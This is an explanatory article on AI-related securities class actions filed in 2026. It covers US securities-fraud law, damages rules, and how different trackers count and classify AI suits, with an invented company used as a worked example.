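# AI-Related Securities Class Actions in 2026

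## What is a securities class action, and who counts them?

In a securities class action, one or a few investors allege that a company misled investors, and sue on behalf of everyone who bought its shares or other securities during a set period, called the class period. In the United States, most of these suits rest on two statutes, the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which mainly governs later trading. Recent waves of suits have concerned COVID-19, cryptocurrencies and data breaches, and the largest current wave concerns artificial intelligence. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), which draws on a database run with Stanford Law School, counted 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025.

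According to press coverage, AI-related securities class actions "dominate" new filings. To judge that claim, readers need to know that the sums in the headlines are falls in companies' market value, of which investors can usually recover only a small part.

### From the first statement to the settlement

Larkfield, an invented software company, tells investors for a year that its AI system handles most customer orders without human help, and its shares trade at $100. Then a newspaper reports that contract workers handle most of the orders. On the same day, Larkfield announces weak quarterly sales, and the shares close at $75.

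Within days or weeks of the price fall, a law firm that specialises in these cases files a complaint in federal court in the name of a shareholder. The firm typically works for a share of what the class recovers, so it has reason to sue when a large price fall can plausibly be blamed on a false statement. Other firms may file their own complaints about the same events, and the court usually merges the cases.

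Federal law sets a timetable once a suit is filed. Within 20 days, the first plaintiff must publish a notice of the suit in a national business publication or newswire. Any member of the class then has 60 days to ask to lead the case. The judge considers those requests within 90 days of the notice and presumes that the applicant with the largest financial interest should be lead plaintiff. Often that is a pension fund rather than the person named on the first complaint. The lead plaintiff chooses the class's lawyers, subject to the judge's approval. To deter lawyers from starting suits and finding clients afterwards, Congress requires anyone who wants to represent the class to swear that they did not buy the shares at a lawyer's direction. It also bars anyone from leading more than five such suits in three years unless a court allows more.

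The lead plaintiff usually files a fuller complaint, and the company answers with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case because the complaint is legally insufficient even if its facts are true. While the motion is pending, discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over documents and give testimony) stops, with narrow exceptions. Larkfield's investors must therefore build their complaint from news reports, the company's public filings and whatever former employees will tell them.

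According to NERA's *Federal Filings Rise in the First Half of 2026* (2026), 105 federal suits ended in those six months, 65 by dismissal and 40 by settlement. Those suits began in different years, so the split is only a rough guide to how likely a new suit is to be dismissed.

If the complaint survives, discovery begins and the judge decides whether to certify the class, which would allow one case to resolve all the investors' claims. Most surviving cases then settle. NERA found a median settlement of $18 million in the first half of 2026 and an average of $54 million, which a few large settlements pulled up. Trials are rare. Cornerstone Research found three that reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, and no earlier year since 2009 had more than one. One jury found Elon Musk liable for statements about fake accounts on Twitter. The other two juries cleared Exxon Mobil and the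 defendants in a case about the vaccine maker Vaxart.

### What investors have to prove

The main US ban on securities fraud is Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act, together with Rule 10b-5, the regulation that puts it into effect. All 15 of the AI-related suits in Cornerstone's count invoked it. A plaintiff must prove that:

- the defendant made a false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
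- the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important;
- the defendant acted with scienter, which is an intent to deceive or severe recklessness about the truth;
- the investor relied on the statement;
- the investor suffered an economic loss;
- the falsehood caused that loss, a requirement that lawyers call loss causation.

A company's silence is usually not enough to support a claim. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors sued the owner of a fuel-storage business after its shares fell 41%, because it had not discussed a coming shipping rule that threatened demand for one of the fuels it stored. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b) covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions, so the investors had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Larkfield's boast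 about its AI system would be such a statement. If Larkfield had never described how it processed orders, its investors would have had a much weaker case.

A risk warning can mislead people if it says something "may" happen when it already has. But in May 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the dismissal of a suit over the clothing retailer Gap's warning that it might misjudge demand. The judges reasoned that clothing retailers regularly misjudge demand, and that no reasonable investor would have read such a general warning as an assurance that Gap had not recently done so.

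Most shareholders never read the statement they sue over, so proving reliance on it would be difficult for a whole class. The Supreme Court largely removed this obstacle in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Courts may presume that the price of a share in an efficient market reflects all public, material information, including false information, so anyone who bought at the market price relied on the falsehood indirectly. In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), the Court declined to overturn that presumption. The Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud Class Action Certification* (2014) explains that the Court also let defendants rebut it before certification with evidence that the misstatement did not affect the price.

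Section 11 of the 1933 Act is narrower but much easier on plaintiffs. It applies to registration statements, the documents that a company files before it sells securities to the public. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets buyers sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the document, the underwriters who sold the shares, and accountants or other experts who certified parts of it. Buyers do not have to prove intent, and they normally have to prove reliance only if they bought after the company had published a later earnings statement covering at least twelve months. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate, but the company cannot use this defence. Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that the law required the company to state, while Rule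 10b-5(b) on its own does not.

The main difficulty with a Section 11 claim is tracing, which means buyers must show that their securities came from the offering that the faulty document covered. In March 2026 the Second Circuit rejected a Section 11 claim against Barclays because the investors had acquired their securities through a reverse split, which the registration statement did not cover. Only one of the 15 AI-related suits included a Section 11 claim, so in nearly all of them the plaintiffs must prove scienter, which is harder.

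### The 1995 Act

Congress made that task even harder with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which it passed to curb abusive suits. A plaintiff in an ordinary civil case can allege a state of mind in general terms and look for the evidence in discovery. Under the 1995 Act, a complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and set out particular facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter. If the complaint does not meet these requirements, the judge must dismiss it when a defendant asks.

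The Act did not define a strong inference, and for a decade the appeals courts applied different standards. *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007), a case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, called this "disarray". The U.S. Supreme Court set the current test in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd*, also in 2007. The judge must weigh innocent explanations against guilty ones, and the complaint survives only if the inference of scienter is cogent and at least as compelling as any plausible alternative, so a cogent inference that is only equally compelling is enough.

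In Larkfield's case, the guilty explanation is that the chief executive knew about the contract workers. The innocent one is that the chief executive believed inflated figures passed on by the engineers. A complaint will probably fail if it shows only that the claim was false, but it has a good chance if it also describes a former manager who showed the chief executive the true figures a month before the claim.

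The Act also protects predictions. The U.S. Code defines forward-looking statements to include revenue projections and management's plans for future products. A company is not liable for such a statement under Section 10(b) if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the plaintiff must prove that whoever made or approved the statement actually knew it was false; recklessness is not enough. A matching rule in the U.S. Code covers claims under the 1933 Act. The protection does not cover statements made in an initial public offering or financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules.

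How a company phrases its claims therefore matters a good deal. Warnings can protect a prediction, such as "We expect our AI to handle most orders by next year," but not a statement about the present, such as "Our AI handles most orders."

### Why a $25 fall is not $25 in damages

Larkfield's shares fell from $100 to $75 on a day with two pieces of bad news. Suppose $15 of the fall came from the newspaper report, which corrected the falsehood, and $10 came from the weak sales, which Larkfield had not lied about. An investor who bought at $100 during the class period and still held the share that day lost $25 but can recover at most $15, because the weak sales would have cost them the other $10 even if Larkfield had been honest. Another investor who bought at $100 and sold at $100 the week before has no claim, because they overpaid by $15 but passed the overpayment on to the next buyer.

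The leading authority on this point is the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo*. Dura sold an antibiotic and was developing an asthma inhaler. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud* (2005), investors complained that the company had been falsely optimistic about both. In February 1998 Dura forecast lower revenue and earnings, and its shares fell 47% the next day. It did not disclose until November that regulators would not approve the inhaler. The trial judge dismissed the inhaler claim because the complaint did not connect the regulators' decision with the February fall.

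The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, revived the claim, holding that investors needed to show only that the misstatement had inflated the price they paid. Other appeals courts had required more, and the Supreme Court sided with them, 9–0. The justices held that investors must plead and prove that the falsehood caused them an actual loss, and that an inflated purchase price is not in itself a loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Raise the Bar on Stock Fraud Cases* quoted Justice Stephen Breyer's explanation that a lower price may instead reflect "changed economic circumstances" or new facts about an industry.

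*Dura* gave no formula for damages and left other questions open. In *Understanding Dura* (2005), Merritt Fox, a law professor at Columbia, called the holding "extremely narrow" and its reasoning confused. He argued that investors are injured when they overpay at purchase, so courts need only ask whether the falsehood inflated the price and whether the investor resold before the inflation disappeared.

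For Larkfield, both approaches give $15. They give different results when the price does not drop neatly on the day the truth comes out, perhaps because the truth leaked out over months or because good news arrived at the same time. Fox thought investors should sometimes be able to prove inflation by other means, but the Court did not decide whether they could.

The 1995 Act also caps damages at the difference between what the investor paid and the share's average closing price over the 90 days after the correction. For someone who sells within the 90 days, the average runs only to the date of sale. If Larkfield's shares recovered and averaged $92 over the 90 days, an investor who had bought at $100 and kept the share could recover no more than $8. Under Section 11, by contrast, if Larkfield had made the same false claim in the registration statement for an offering at $100, and the shares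 were still worth $75 when the investors sued, the starting figure would be the full $25. Larkfield would then have to prove that $10 of it had some other cause.

In a real case, each side hires economists to estimate a figure like the $15 by separating the effect of the corrected falsehood from everything else that moved the price. Investors can lose on this point alone. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, reversed the certification of a class of Boeing shareholders. Their expert had listed possible ways to calculate the inflation in Boeing's share price without committing to one.

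The loss totals reported in the press differ from damages in the same way, but on a larger scale. If Larkfield has 100 million shares, its market value fell by $2.5 billion in a day. Damages would be much lower, at most $15 a share, and only on shares that investors had bought during the class period and still held. Cornerstone Research, which publishes the most widely quoted loss totals, warns against treating them as a measure of liability or potential damages.

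### The trackers

Most of the published figures come from firms that sell services to people with a stake in these suits.

Cornerstone Research is an economic consulting firm founded in 1989 that has more than 1,000 professionals. Law firms and their clients hire it for analysis and expert witnesses in large disputes. Cornerstone and Stanford Law School sponsor the Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a database of suits. This database and a second Stanford collection together yield 7,073 federal filings since 1996. Several complaints with the same allegations against the same defendant count as one filing. Cornerstone's preferred measure, core filings, excludes federal suits that challenge only a merger or acquisition.

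NERA, a rival consultancy, also works for litigants and their lawyers. Its economists estimate damages, predict settlement amounts and testify as experts. NERA counts only federal suits, while Cornerstone's headline total also includes suits that investors bring in state courts under the 1933 Act.

Gallagher, an insurance broker, takes its figures from the D&O Databox, which goes back more than 30 years and which it acquired along with the brokerage Woodruff Sawyer. "D&O" stands for directors and officers, whose liability insurance pays much of the cost of defending and settling these suits. Huskins (2026) presents Gallagher's midyear figures for its clients, the companies that buy this insurance.

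The D&O Diary is a blog by Kevin LaCroix, a lawyer at an insurance intermediary that specialises in directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance. Its readers are largely insurers, brokers and lawyers. LaCroix often discusses new complaints individually, which the consultancies' reports rarely do.

Cornerstone, NERA and Gallagher all have a commercial reason to keep litigation risk in the news. That is little reason to distrust their totals, which anyone can check against court records. Their counts for the first half of 2026 are fairly close, at 121 suits for Cornerstone, 118 for NERA and 113 for Gallagher. Deciding which of those suits are about AI requires more judgment.

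## Do AI suits dominate the 2026 filings?

AI suits are far from dominating the 2026 filings by number. On 29 July 2026, Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School reported that investors had filed 121 securities class actions in the first half of the year, up from 114 in the first half of 2025 and 93 in the second. Of the 121, 117 were core filings, which exclude merger suits. Fifteen of the core filings, or 13%, were about AI.

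The word "dominate" comes from InvestmentNews' *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (2026), an article for financial advisers published two days later. Its second paragraph gives the 13% figure. The article also describes two court circuits as continuing to "dominate" because they received 70% of core federal filings, which is a much more natural use of the word.

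The 15 AI suits account for 73% of the market value lost, so the headline would be easier to defend if it were about losses rather than the number of suits. Joseph Grundfest, the Stanford law professor who is principal investigator at the clearinghouse, called AI cases "a modest share of total filings but an outsized share of alleged investor losses" in Cornerstone Research's press release, *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026) quoted the remark a few days later under a more careful headline.

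### Larger groups than AI

AI does lead one list. Cornerstone follows five themes, which it calls trend categories, and in the first half of 2026 it counted:

- 15 suits about AI;
- 8 about SPACs, which are shell companies that raise money on the stock market in order to buy another business;
- 3 about cryptocurrency;
- none about COVID-19, for the first time since 2019;
- none about cybersecurity, for the first time since 2016.

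Most suits fit none of these five trend categories. Cornerstone counts the categories only among the 115 core federal filings (the other two core filings were in state courts). The five together cover at most 26 of the 115, and fewer if any suit belongs to more than one.

AI's lead is also recent, and it is partly due to the decline of the other themes. Cornerstone Research's 2025 figures imply four AI suits and five SPAC suits in the second half of that year, so AI was not the largest category. SPAC suits were once a larger share of total filings than AI suits are now. Cornerstone counted 33 in 2021, about 15% of that year's filings, and 27 in 2023.

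Several categories of defendant each account for more suits than AI does. Twenty-nine of the core filings, a quarter of the total, were against biotechnology, pharmaceutical and other healthcare companies, almost twice the number of AI suits. Another 24 were against technology companies, whether or not AI was involved, and 23 were against companies with headquarters outside the United States. These categories overlap with one another and with AI, because a single suit can accuse a foreign technology company of lying about its AI.

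An independent tally supports this. The D&O Diary's *Securities Lawsuit Filings Up in Year's First Half* (2026) counted 118 federal suits and sorted them by the government's standard industry codes. Drug companies faced the most, with 19. Computer programming and data processing companies were second with 17, counting all suits against them, whether or not the allegations involved AI.

Merger suits of the kind that core filings exclude dominated the second half of 2017, when they made up 102 of the 190 class actions investors filed, or 54%. AI suits would have needed to number about 65 in the first half of 2026 to reach the same share.

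### Did AI suits drive the rise?

The press coverage also claims that AI suits caused most of the increase in filings. InvestmentNews made this claim, as did the legal newspaper Daily Journal in *Stanford report finds investor claims rising with AI boom* (2026). Risk & Insurance put it in a title, *AI-Related Lawsuits Drive Sharp Rise In Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). According to CFO Dive (2026), a news site for finance executives, AI cases against technology companies made up most of the increase in federal suits.

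Cornerstone itself made a narrower claim. It wrote in its press release that the increase in filings "coincided with" a surge in litigation over AI and technology companies, and it named AI as the main cause only of the increase within the technology sector. Kevin LaCroix of The D&O Diary, quoted in Dunshee's *Securities Class Actions* (2026), attributed the overall rise to several trends.

AI suits contributed more to the rise in filings than any other theme, but they account for less than half of it. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, AI suits rose from 4 to 15 and all filings rose from 93 to 121, so AI accounts for 11 of the 28 additional suits, or 39%. Without any AI suits in either period, filings would still have risen by 19%, from 89 to 106.

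Suits against foreign companies contributed about as much. Cornerstone counted 23 in the first half of 2026, up from about 11 in the second half of 2025 and equal to the total for all of 2025. Many of the new suits alleged "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which insiders inflate the price of a thinly traded stock and then sell. Suits against companies in the sector that includes healthcare and other consumer staples rose from 35 to 44.

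The comparison period matters even more. The second half of 2025 had only 90 core filings, the fewest in any half-year since 2017. Cornerstone attributed much of that drop to the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, and where core federal filings fell from 20 to 6. Filings also tend to be higher in the first half of the year, which averaged 115 core filings between 2017 and 2025, compared with 105 in the second half, so 117 is close to normal for a first half.

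Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filing Activity Increased in First Half of 2024* (2024) reported six AI suits in the first half of 2024, the first six months for which the firm tracked the category. The full-year total was 15, so the second half must have added about nine.

| Half-year | All filings | AI-related | All others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 H1 | 111 | 6 | 105 |
| 2024 H2 | 115 | 9 | 106 |
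| 2025 H1 | 114 | 12 | 102 |
| 2025 H2 | 93 | 4 | 89 |
| 2026 H1 | 121 | 15 | 106 |

Suits unrelated to AI fell sharply in late 2025 and then returned to their 2024 level. This recovery accounts for most of the 30% jump reported in headlines. Compared with the first half of 2025, total filings rose by only seven, or 6%, and AI suits rose by three, from 12 to 15. The increase in AI suits could easily be chance. If they arrived at random at the same underlying rate in both periods, a gap of at least three would appear about 70% of the time.

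The claim that AI is pushing up the number of securities suits looks much stronger over two years than over six months. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, filings rose by ten and AI suits rose by nine.

Even so, the subtraction treats every AI suit as additional, and some probably are not. A software company whose shares collapse may well face a suit whatever it said about AI. If it promoted its AI, the complaint will probably mention that, and the suit will count as an AI suit. Earlier themes give some reason to suspect this substitution. COVID-19 suits fell from 15 in 2024 to none in the first half of 2026, but the number of suits outside the AI category hardly changed. Counts alone cannot show how many of the AI suits lawyers would have filed anyway.

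### The technology sector

Cornerstone makes its claim most strongly for technology companies. Core filings against them rose from 9 to 24, twice the half-year average since 1997. Alexander Aganin, a co-author of the report, said in the press release that AI-related concerns had "primarily fueled" the increase.

Yet the report attributes only seven filings in the sector to AI. Even if technology companies had faced no AI suits in late 2025, those seven would explain slightly less than half of the 15 additional suits, so "partly" would have been a safer word than "primarily".

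Here too, the increase looks large because the starting point, nine technology suits in late 2025, was unusually low. Cornerstone Research counted 23 in the second half of 2024, and the current figure for the first half of 2025 is 21, so the 24 in 2026 are close to the recent norm.

AI suits also extend well beyond the technology sector, with eight of the 15 filed against companies that Cornerstone classes in other sectors. Energy suits of all kinds rose from one to seven, and AI may have contributed to that increase, because Cornerstone's AI category includes disputes over the supply of energy to data centres. Cornerstone does not publish a sector breakdown of the eight suits, which would show whether it did.

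### Where investors sued

Investors filed more of the AI suits in the Ninth Circuit than in any other.

| Circuit | AI-related suits | All core federal filings, 2026 H1 | All core federal filings, 2025 H2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ninth (California and the West) | 6 | 34 | 23 |
| Second (New York, Connecticut, Vermont) | 3 | 46 | 34 |
| Third (New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware) | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Sixth (Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky, Tennessee) | 1 | 5 | 4 |
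| First (Massachusetts and nearby states) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| All others | 0 | 11 | 13 |

Three of the six suits in the Ninth Circuit were in California, two in Washington and one in Nevada. Many of the largest technology companies are based in California and Washington, so the concentration is not surprising.

Filings increased by 12 in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, more than in any other circuit. Cornerstone attributes the increase mainly to suits against technology companies, which rose from one to 11. But only three suits in the circuit were about AI, so at least eight of the 11 technology suits, and most of the increase, must have been about something else. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI suits against technology companies made up most of the surge.

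It is only partly clear what else was happening in New York. Nearly all of the recent pump-and-dump suits were in the Second Circuit, but Cornerstone does not report how many of their targets were technology companies. By The D&O Diary's count, 36 of the 118 suits were filed in the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court that covers Manhattan, compared with 20 in the Northern District of California.

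### Will AI suits double in 2026?

Cornerstone also reported that AI suits were on pace to nearly double in 2026. This projection doubles the 15 suits filed in the first six months to get 30 for the year, compared with 16 in all of 2025. It assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, but AI suits have not been filed at such a steady rate in the past.

Cornerstone Research made a very similar statement a year earlier. It had counted 12 AI suits by the middle of 2025, which would come to 24 over a full year, and wrote in *Securities Class Action Filings Remain Steady While Size of Filings Increased Substantially* (2025) that the category was "on pace to far exceed" the 2024 total of 15. Investors then filed only four more, bringing the 2025 total to 16, one more than in 2024. Doubling the midyear count also overestimated filings as a whole, though by less. It gave 228 for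 2025, and the final count was 207.

In 2024, by contrast, doubling the six AI suits filed in the first half would have underestimated the full-year total, giving 12 instead of 15.

Two years are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest a range. If the ratio of second-half to first-half suits matches 2025's, the second half of 2026 would add five suits, for a total of 20. If it matches 2024's, the total would be about 37. Either total would be a record in Cornerstone's data, but only the second would be a doubling.

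The projection of 30 AI suits for the year is uncertain for two more reasons. First, filings of all kinds slowed from 69 in the first quarter to 52 in the second. They slowed in the same way in 2025, from 67 to 47, before a weak second half. Second, the number of AI suits is small enough that a few law firms can change it noticeably. Pomerantz and Glancy Prongay Wolke & Rotter together filed eight of the 15, and if either had filed two fewer, the projection would have dropped by four.

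Readers can also mistake an annualised figure for a count. CFO Dive reported six cryptocurrency suits in the first half of 2026, but only three had been filed. Six was Cornerstone's projection for the whole year.

At midyear, it was much safer to predict that 2026 would set a record, since that required only two more AI suits in six months. Later figures make a total near 30 plausible too. The D&O Diary, which keeps its own count, had recorded 24 AI suits by the end of September, according to The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). However, AI's share of new suits had barely moved, at just under 14%.

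## What makes a suit AI-related?

Cornerstone Research counts a suit as AI-related if it meets two conditions. First, the company being sued must develop AI models, make products used in AI infrastructure, or use AI models in its business. Second, the allegations must relate to AI, or to risks of using AI that the company misrepresented or failed to disclose. Machine learning and autonomous driving count as AI.

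The suit over Larkfield's boast about its AI system would meet both parts. A suit against Larkfield over a sales forecast alone would fail the second part, however much AI the company used.

Almost any large company now uses AI for some business purpose, so the first part of the test probably excludes few defendants. Whether a case counts as AI-related therefore depends mostly on the second part, but Cornerstone does not specify how large a role AI must play in the allegations. WTW's *More buzz than sting* (2025), a review by an insurance broker, describes the AI cases on Stanford's list as related "in some way" to AI, and the test does not allow a much more precise description.

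A suit can be labeled AI-related without being mainly about AI. Cornerstone counted 36 AI suits from 2021 to 2024 and also placed seven of them in its SPAC or cybersecurity categories.

### From software to data centres

Cornerstone divides AI suits by what the allegations concern:

- **AI development:** building AI models, machine-learning algorithms or automation tools for customers to use.
- **AI usage:** using AI to improve existing products.
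- **AI infrastructure and hardware:** what AI runs on, such as cloud computing platforms and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the computing.
- **Data centres:** the physical sites, including land purchases and the supply of energy.
- **Autonomous vehicles:** self-driving vehicles and their software.
- **Other:** anything else that passes the two-part test.

An autonomous-vehicle suit cannot belong to any other group, but the remaining groups can overlap. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a review by the consultancy Charles River Associates, describes a January 2026 suit by investors against CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The investors allege that CoreWeave understated the risk of relying on a single data-centre supplier. By Cornerstone's definitions, the suit belongs to both the infrastructure and data-centre groups.

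| AI suits in Cornerstone's count | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 H1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI development only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| AI usage only | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All other groups and combinations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

From 2020 to 2023, the most common AI suits were against companies that had added AI to existing products, with 12 of 26. In 2024, suits about AI development were the most common, with nine of 15. In 2025, six suits concerned only infrastructure or hardware, and another six concerned only development.

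Investors filed five AI suits concerning data centres in six months of 2026, a third of all AI suits in that period, compared with only one from 2020 to 2025. Three of the five also concerned infrastructure or hardware.

Cornerstone also pointed out that none of the AI suits in the first half of 2026 concerned autonomous vehicles, unlike in earlier years. That probably means little, since there were only four such suits between 2020 and 2025, an average of one every 18 months.

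Suits over data centres have broadened the meaning of "AI-related". Such a suit may concern construction delays, power contracts or the loss of a tenant, and the two sides may agree about how well the AI works. It is more like an ordinary dispute over a factory that opened late than like the suit against Larkfield.

### Why the counts differ

NERA counted 18 AI suits in the first half of 2026, three more than Cornerstone. Gallagher's *D&O Databox 2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026) classified 15 of 113 suits, or 13%, as AI-related. CRA's *Section 10(b) and Section 11 Filings and Settlements* (2026) found only six among 117. CRA took its data from ISS, which tracks securities suits for institutional investors.

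| Tracker | 2025 H1 | All of 2025 | 2026 H1 | Share of suits, 2026 H1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cornerstone | 12 | 16 | 15 | 13% |
| NERA | – | 17 | 18 | 15% |
| Gallagher | – | about 12 | 15 | 13% |
| CRA, from ISS data | 10 | 12 | 6 | 5% |

The trackers start from nearly the same suits. NERA counts 118 federal suits and Cornerstone counts 119, including four merger suits. The gap of three AI suits between them therefore almost certainly comes from how they label suits. NERA does not define an AI-related suit in the summary of its half-year figures. For 2025, NERA economists Flores, Starykh and Velikova counted 17 suits with "AI-related claims" in *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*. That phrase could cover a complaint in which AI is one claim among several.

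Gallagher covers suits by holders of common or preferred stock in federal and state courts, excluding merger suits. It describes its 2025 cases as alleging share-price declines resulting from "AI-related business strategies", and its 2026 cases more loosely as "involving AI issues". Huskins, summarising the same data, calls the category "AI in business". Gallagher's total of 15 matches Cornerstone's, but the two firms may not have counted the same 15 suits. For 2025, Gallagher classed 6% of roughly 200 suits as AI-related, or about 12, while Cornerstone counted 16.

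In The D&O Diary, Kevin LaCroix cited NERA's 18 when he discussed the half-year reports in July. The blog's own count of 24 by the end of September is compatible with either 15 or 18 at midyear.

CRA's low figure may rise because ISS keeps updating its records. CRA (2026) had already reported five AI suits for the first quarter, which leaves about one for the second. CRA has also counted AI suits another way, and the results show how much the count depends on the method.

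For its separate review of AI litigation, CRA searched court dockets for ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "neural network". Its staff then read the complaints and kept those that made at least one of eight kinds of AI-related allegation, ranging from claims that a company exaggerated what an AI system can do to claims that it concealed its use of AI. Two people divided the complaints between them and a third checked their decisions, but CRA acknowledges that "some degree of subjectivity is inevitable".

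This search found seven AI suits in the first quarter of 2026, compared with five in the ISS data. It found 23 in 2024 and 21 in 2025, whereas CRA (2026) had reported 14 and 12 for those years using the ISS data. CRA's change of method added nine suits to the totals for both 2024 and 2025.

Whether a suit counts as AI-related can also depend on which complaint a tracker reads, because the fuller complaint that a lead plaintiff files later may add or drop allegations about AI. A tracker that labels a suit in the week it is filed could therefore classify it differently from CRA, which read the most recent complaint in each case.

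The loosest criterion requires only that the complaint mention AI. DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025), a law firm's review, draws on complaints with "some reference to AI". This criterion would include some suits in which AI was only a marketing tool. According to The D&O Diary (2026), several complaints about stock-promotion schemes in the first half of 2026 allege that promoters used AI-generated content to attract buyers. Cornerstone's test would probably exclude such a suit if the company itself had nothing to do with AI.

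### The seven cases that Secretariat removed

*Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, by Shah, Riper and Nasta, checked Stanford's list of AI cases against the complaints. The review, published by the consultancy Secretariat in February 2026, began with the 53 cases Stanford had identified by mid-2025. Cornerstone's counts from 2020 to mid-2025 also add up to 53, so this appears to be the list behind the headline figures.

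Shah and colleagues removed seven cases because the complaints made no AI-specific allegations. The defendants were:

- DouYu International Holdings, a Chinese game-streaming company;
- First American Financial, a title insurer;
- Humana, a health insurer;
- Match Group, which owns dating apps;
- Sema4, a genetic-testing company;
- SoundHound AI, which makes voice-recognition software;
- Zymergen, a biotechnology company.

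SoundHound AI is the most surprising name on the list, since the company plainly develops AI, but that satisfies only the first part of Cornerstone's test. If Secretariat read the complaint correctly, the case fails the second part and should not have been on Stanford's list. Removing Zymergen seems even easier to justify, because Gallagher summarises the case as a dispute over revenue growth and product quality at the time of its initial public offering, and does not mention AI.

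Sema4 is harder to classify, because CRA reviewed the same litigation and counted it as AI-related. CRA quotes the investors' description of Sema4's stated mission of using AI for personalised medicine. By itself, that description doesn't accuse the company of anything, which favours Secretariat's reading. But CRA's method required an AI-related allegation, so its reviewers must have found one.

Secretariat's own definition covers suits under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11 that allege AI washing or other misrepresentations of AI capabilities, undisclosed AI risks or limitations, or failures of an AI algorithm. After removing the seven cases, Shah and colleagues searched complaints from the second half of 2025 for new cases. Their final count for 2020–2025 was 51, which implies that they added five. Cornerstone counts 57 for the same years.

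The upward trend looks slightly steeper under Secretariat's stricter reading. Both Secretariat and Cornerstone count 16 suits for 2025, but for 2020–2024 Secretariat counts 35 and Cornerstone 41.

### Is the Intel suit about AI?

On 13 November 2026, shareholders led by a Michigan pension fund sued the chipmaker Intel in federal court in San Jose, California. They accuse Intel of concealing the effect of a long slowdown in personal computer sales, according to *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (Stempel, 2026). The class period runs from 23 July to 29 October, the day Intel forecast weaker revenue and profit than expected. Its shares fell 28.6% the next day, erasing about $140 billion of market value.

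The investors say Intel was too slow to disclose how falling PC sales and excess inventory would hurt revenue. They cite Intel's sale of $23 billion of stock in mid-August, at $95 a share, as evidence of a motive. The suit involves AI because they also say these problems outweighed Intel's gains from data-centre construction and the AI boom.

Stempel's Reuters report on the complaint against Intel began with PC sales. Perera (2026), covering the same complaint for the legal news service Law360, began with AI and reported that the investors accuse Intel of overhyping its ability to profit from the boom. A tracker could classify the suit based on either account.

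Intel meets the first part of Cornerstone's test because it makes data-centre chips, which are AI infrastructure products. The second part requires the allegations to relate to AI. They do if Intel misled investors mainly by overstating what it would gain from AI, but arguably do not if it misled them mainly about PCs and good news about AI failed to make up for the bad. Because the test requires only some relation to AI, Cornerstone would probably count the suit, most likely under infrastructure and hardware.

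Secretariat's definition, read literally, fits Intel's case less well, because the investors do not appear to dispute what Intel's AI chips can do. But Shah and colleagues interpret AI washing broadly enough to include overstated claims that AI was driving revenue or growth. They also discuss a suit against Skyworks, a smartphone chip supplier that allegedly exaggerated its ability to benefit from AI in consumer devices. Intel's case is similar enough that Secretariat would probably include it.

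The suit would almost certainly count as AI-related under CRA's keyword method. One of CRA's eight kinds of allegation covers overstated demand for AI-related products and misleading statements about the business they bring in. DLA Piper's criterion is even easier to meet because it requires only a reference to AI.

Whether the Intel suit counts as AI-related depends on which of Gallagher's descriptions one uses. The suit involves AI issues, as Gallagher's 2026 cases do. Gallagher described its 2025 cases as ones where the share decline resulted from an AI-related business strategy, which is hard to say of Intel because its shares fell after it forecast weak results and a long PC slump. NERA's phrase "AI-related claims" is too general to settle whether the suit counts.

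### How far relabelling would move the trend

Gallagher cautions that some of the cases it labels AI "could be attributed less to AI matters than to broader business performance issues". One of the two main kinds of AI case it describes involves technology products that performed poorly or sold more slowly than expected, and investors sued over such products long before AI. Flores and colleagues found that 43% of the suits filed in 2025 included an allegation about missed earnings guidance, more than five times the share with AI claims, though a single suit can include both.

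Classifying a few suits differently would noticeably change the short-term trend. If Cornerstone had put three fewer suits in the AI category in the first half of 2026, the total would have been 12, the same as a year earlier. AI suits would then account for eight of the 28 additional filings compared with the second half of 2025, or 29% of the increase instead of 39%. If Cornerstone had counted three more, matching NERA's 18, AI suits would account for half of the increase.

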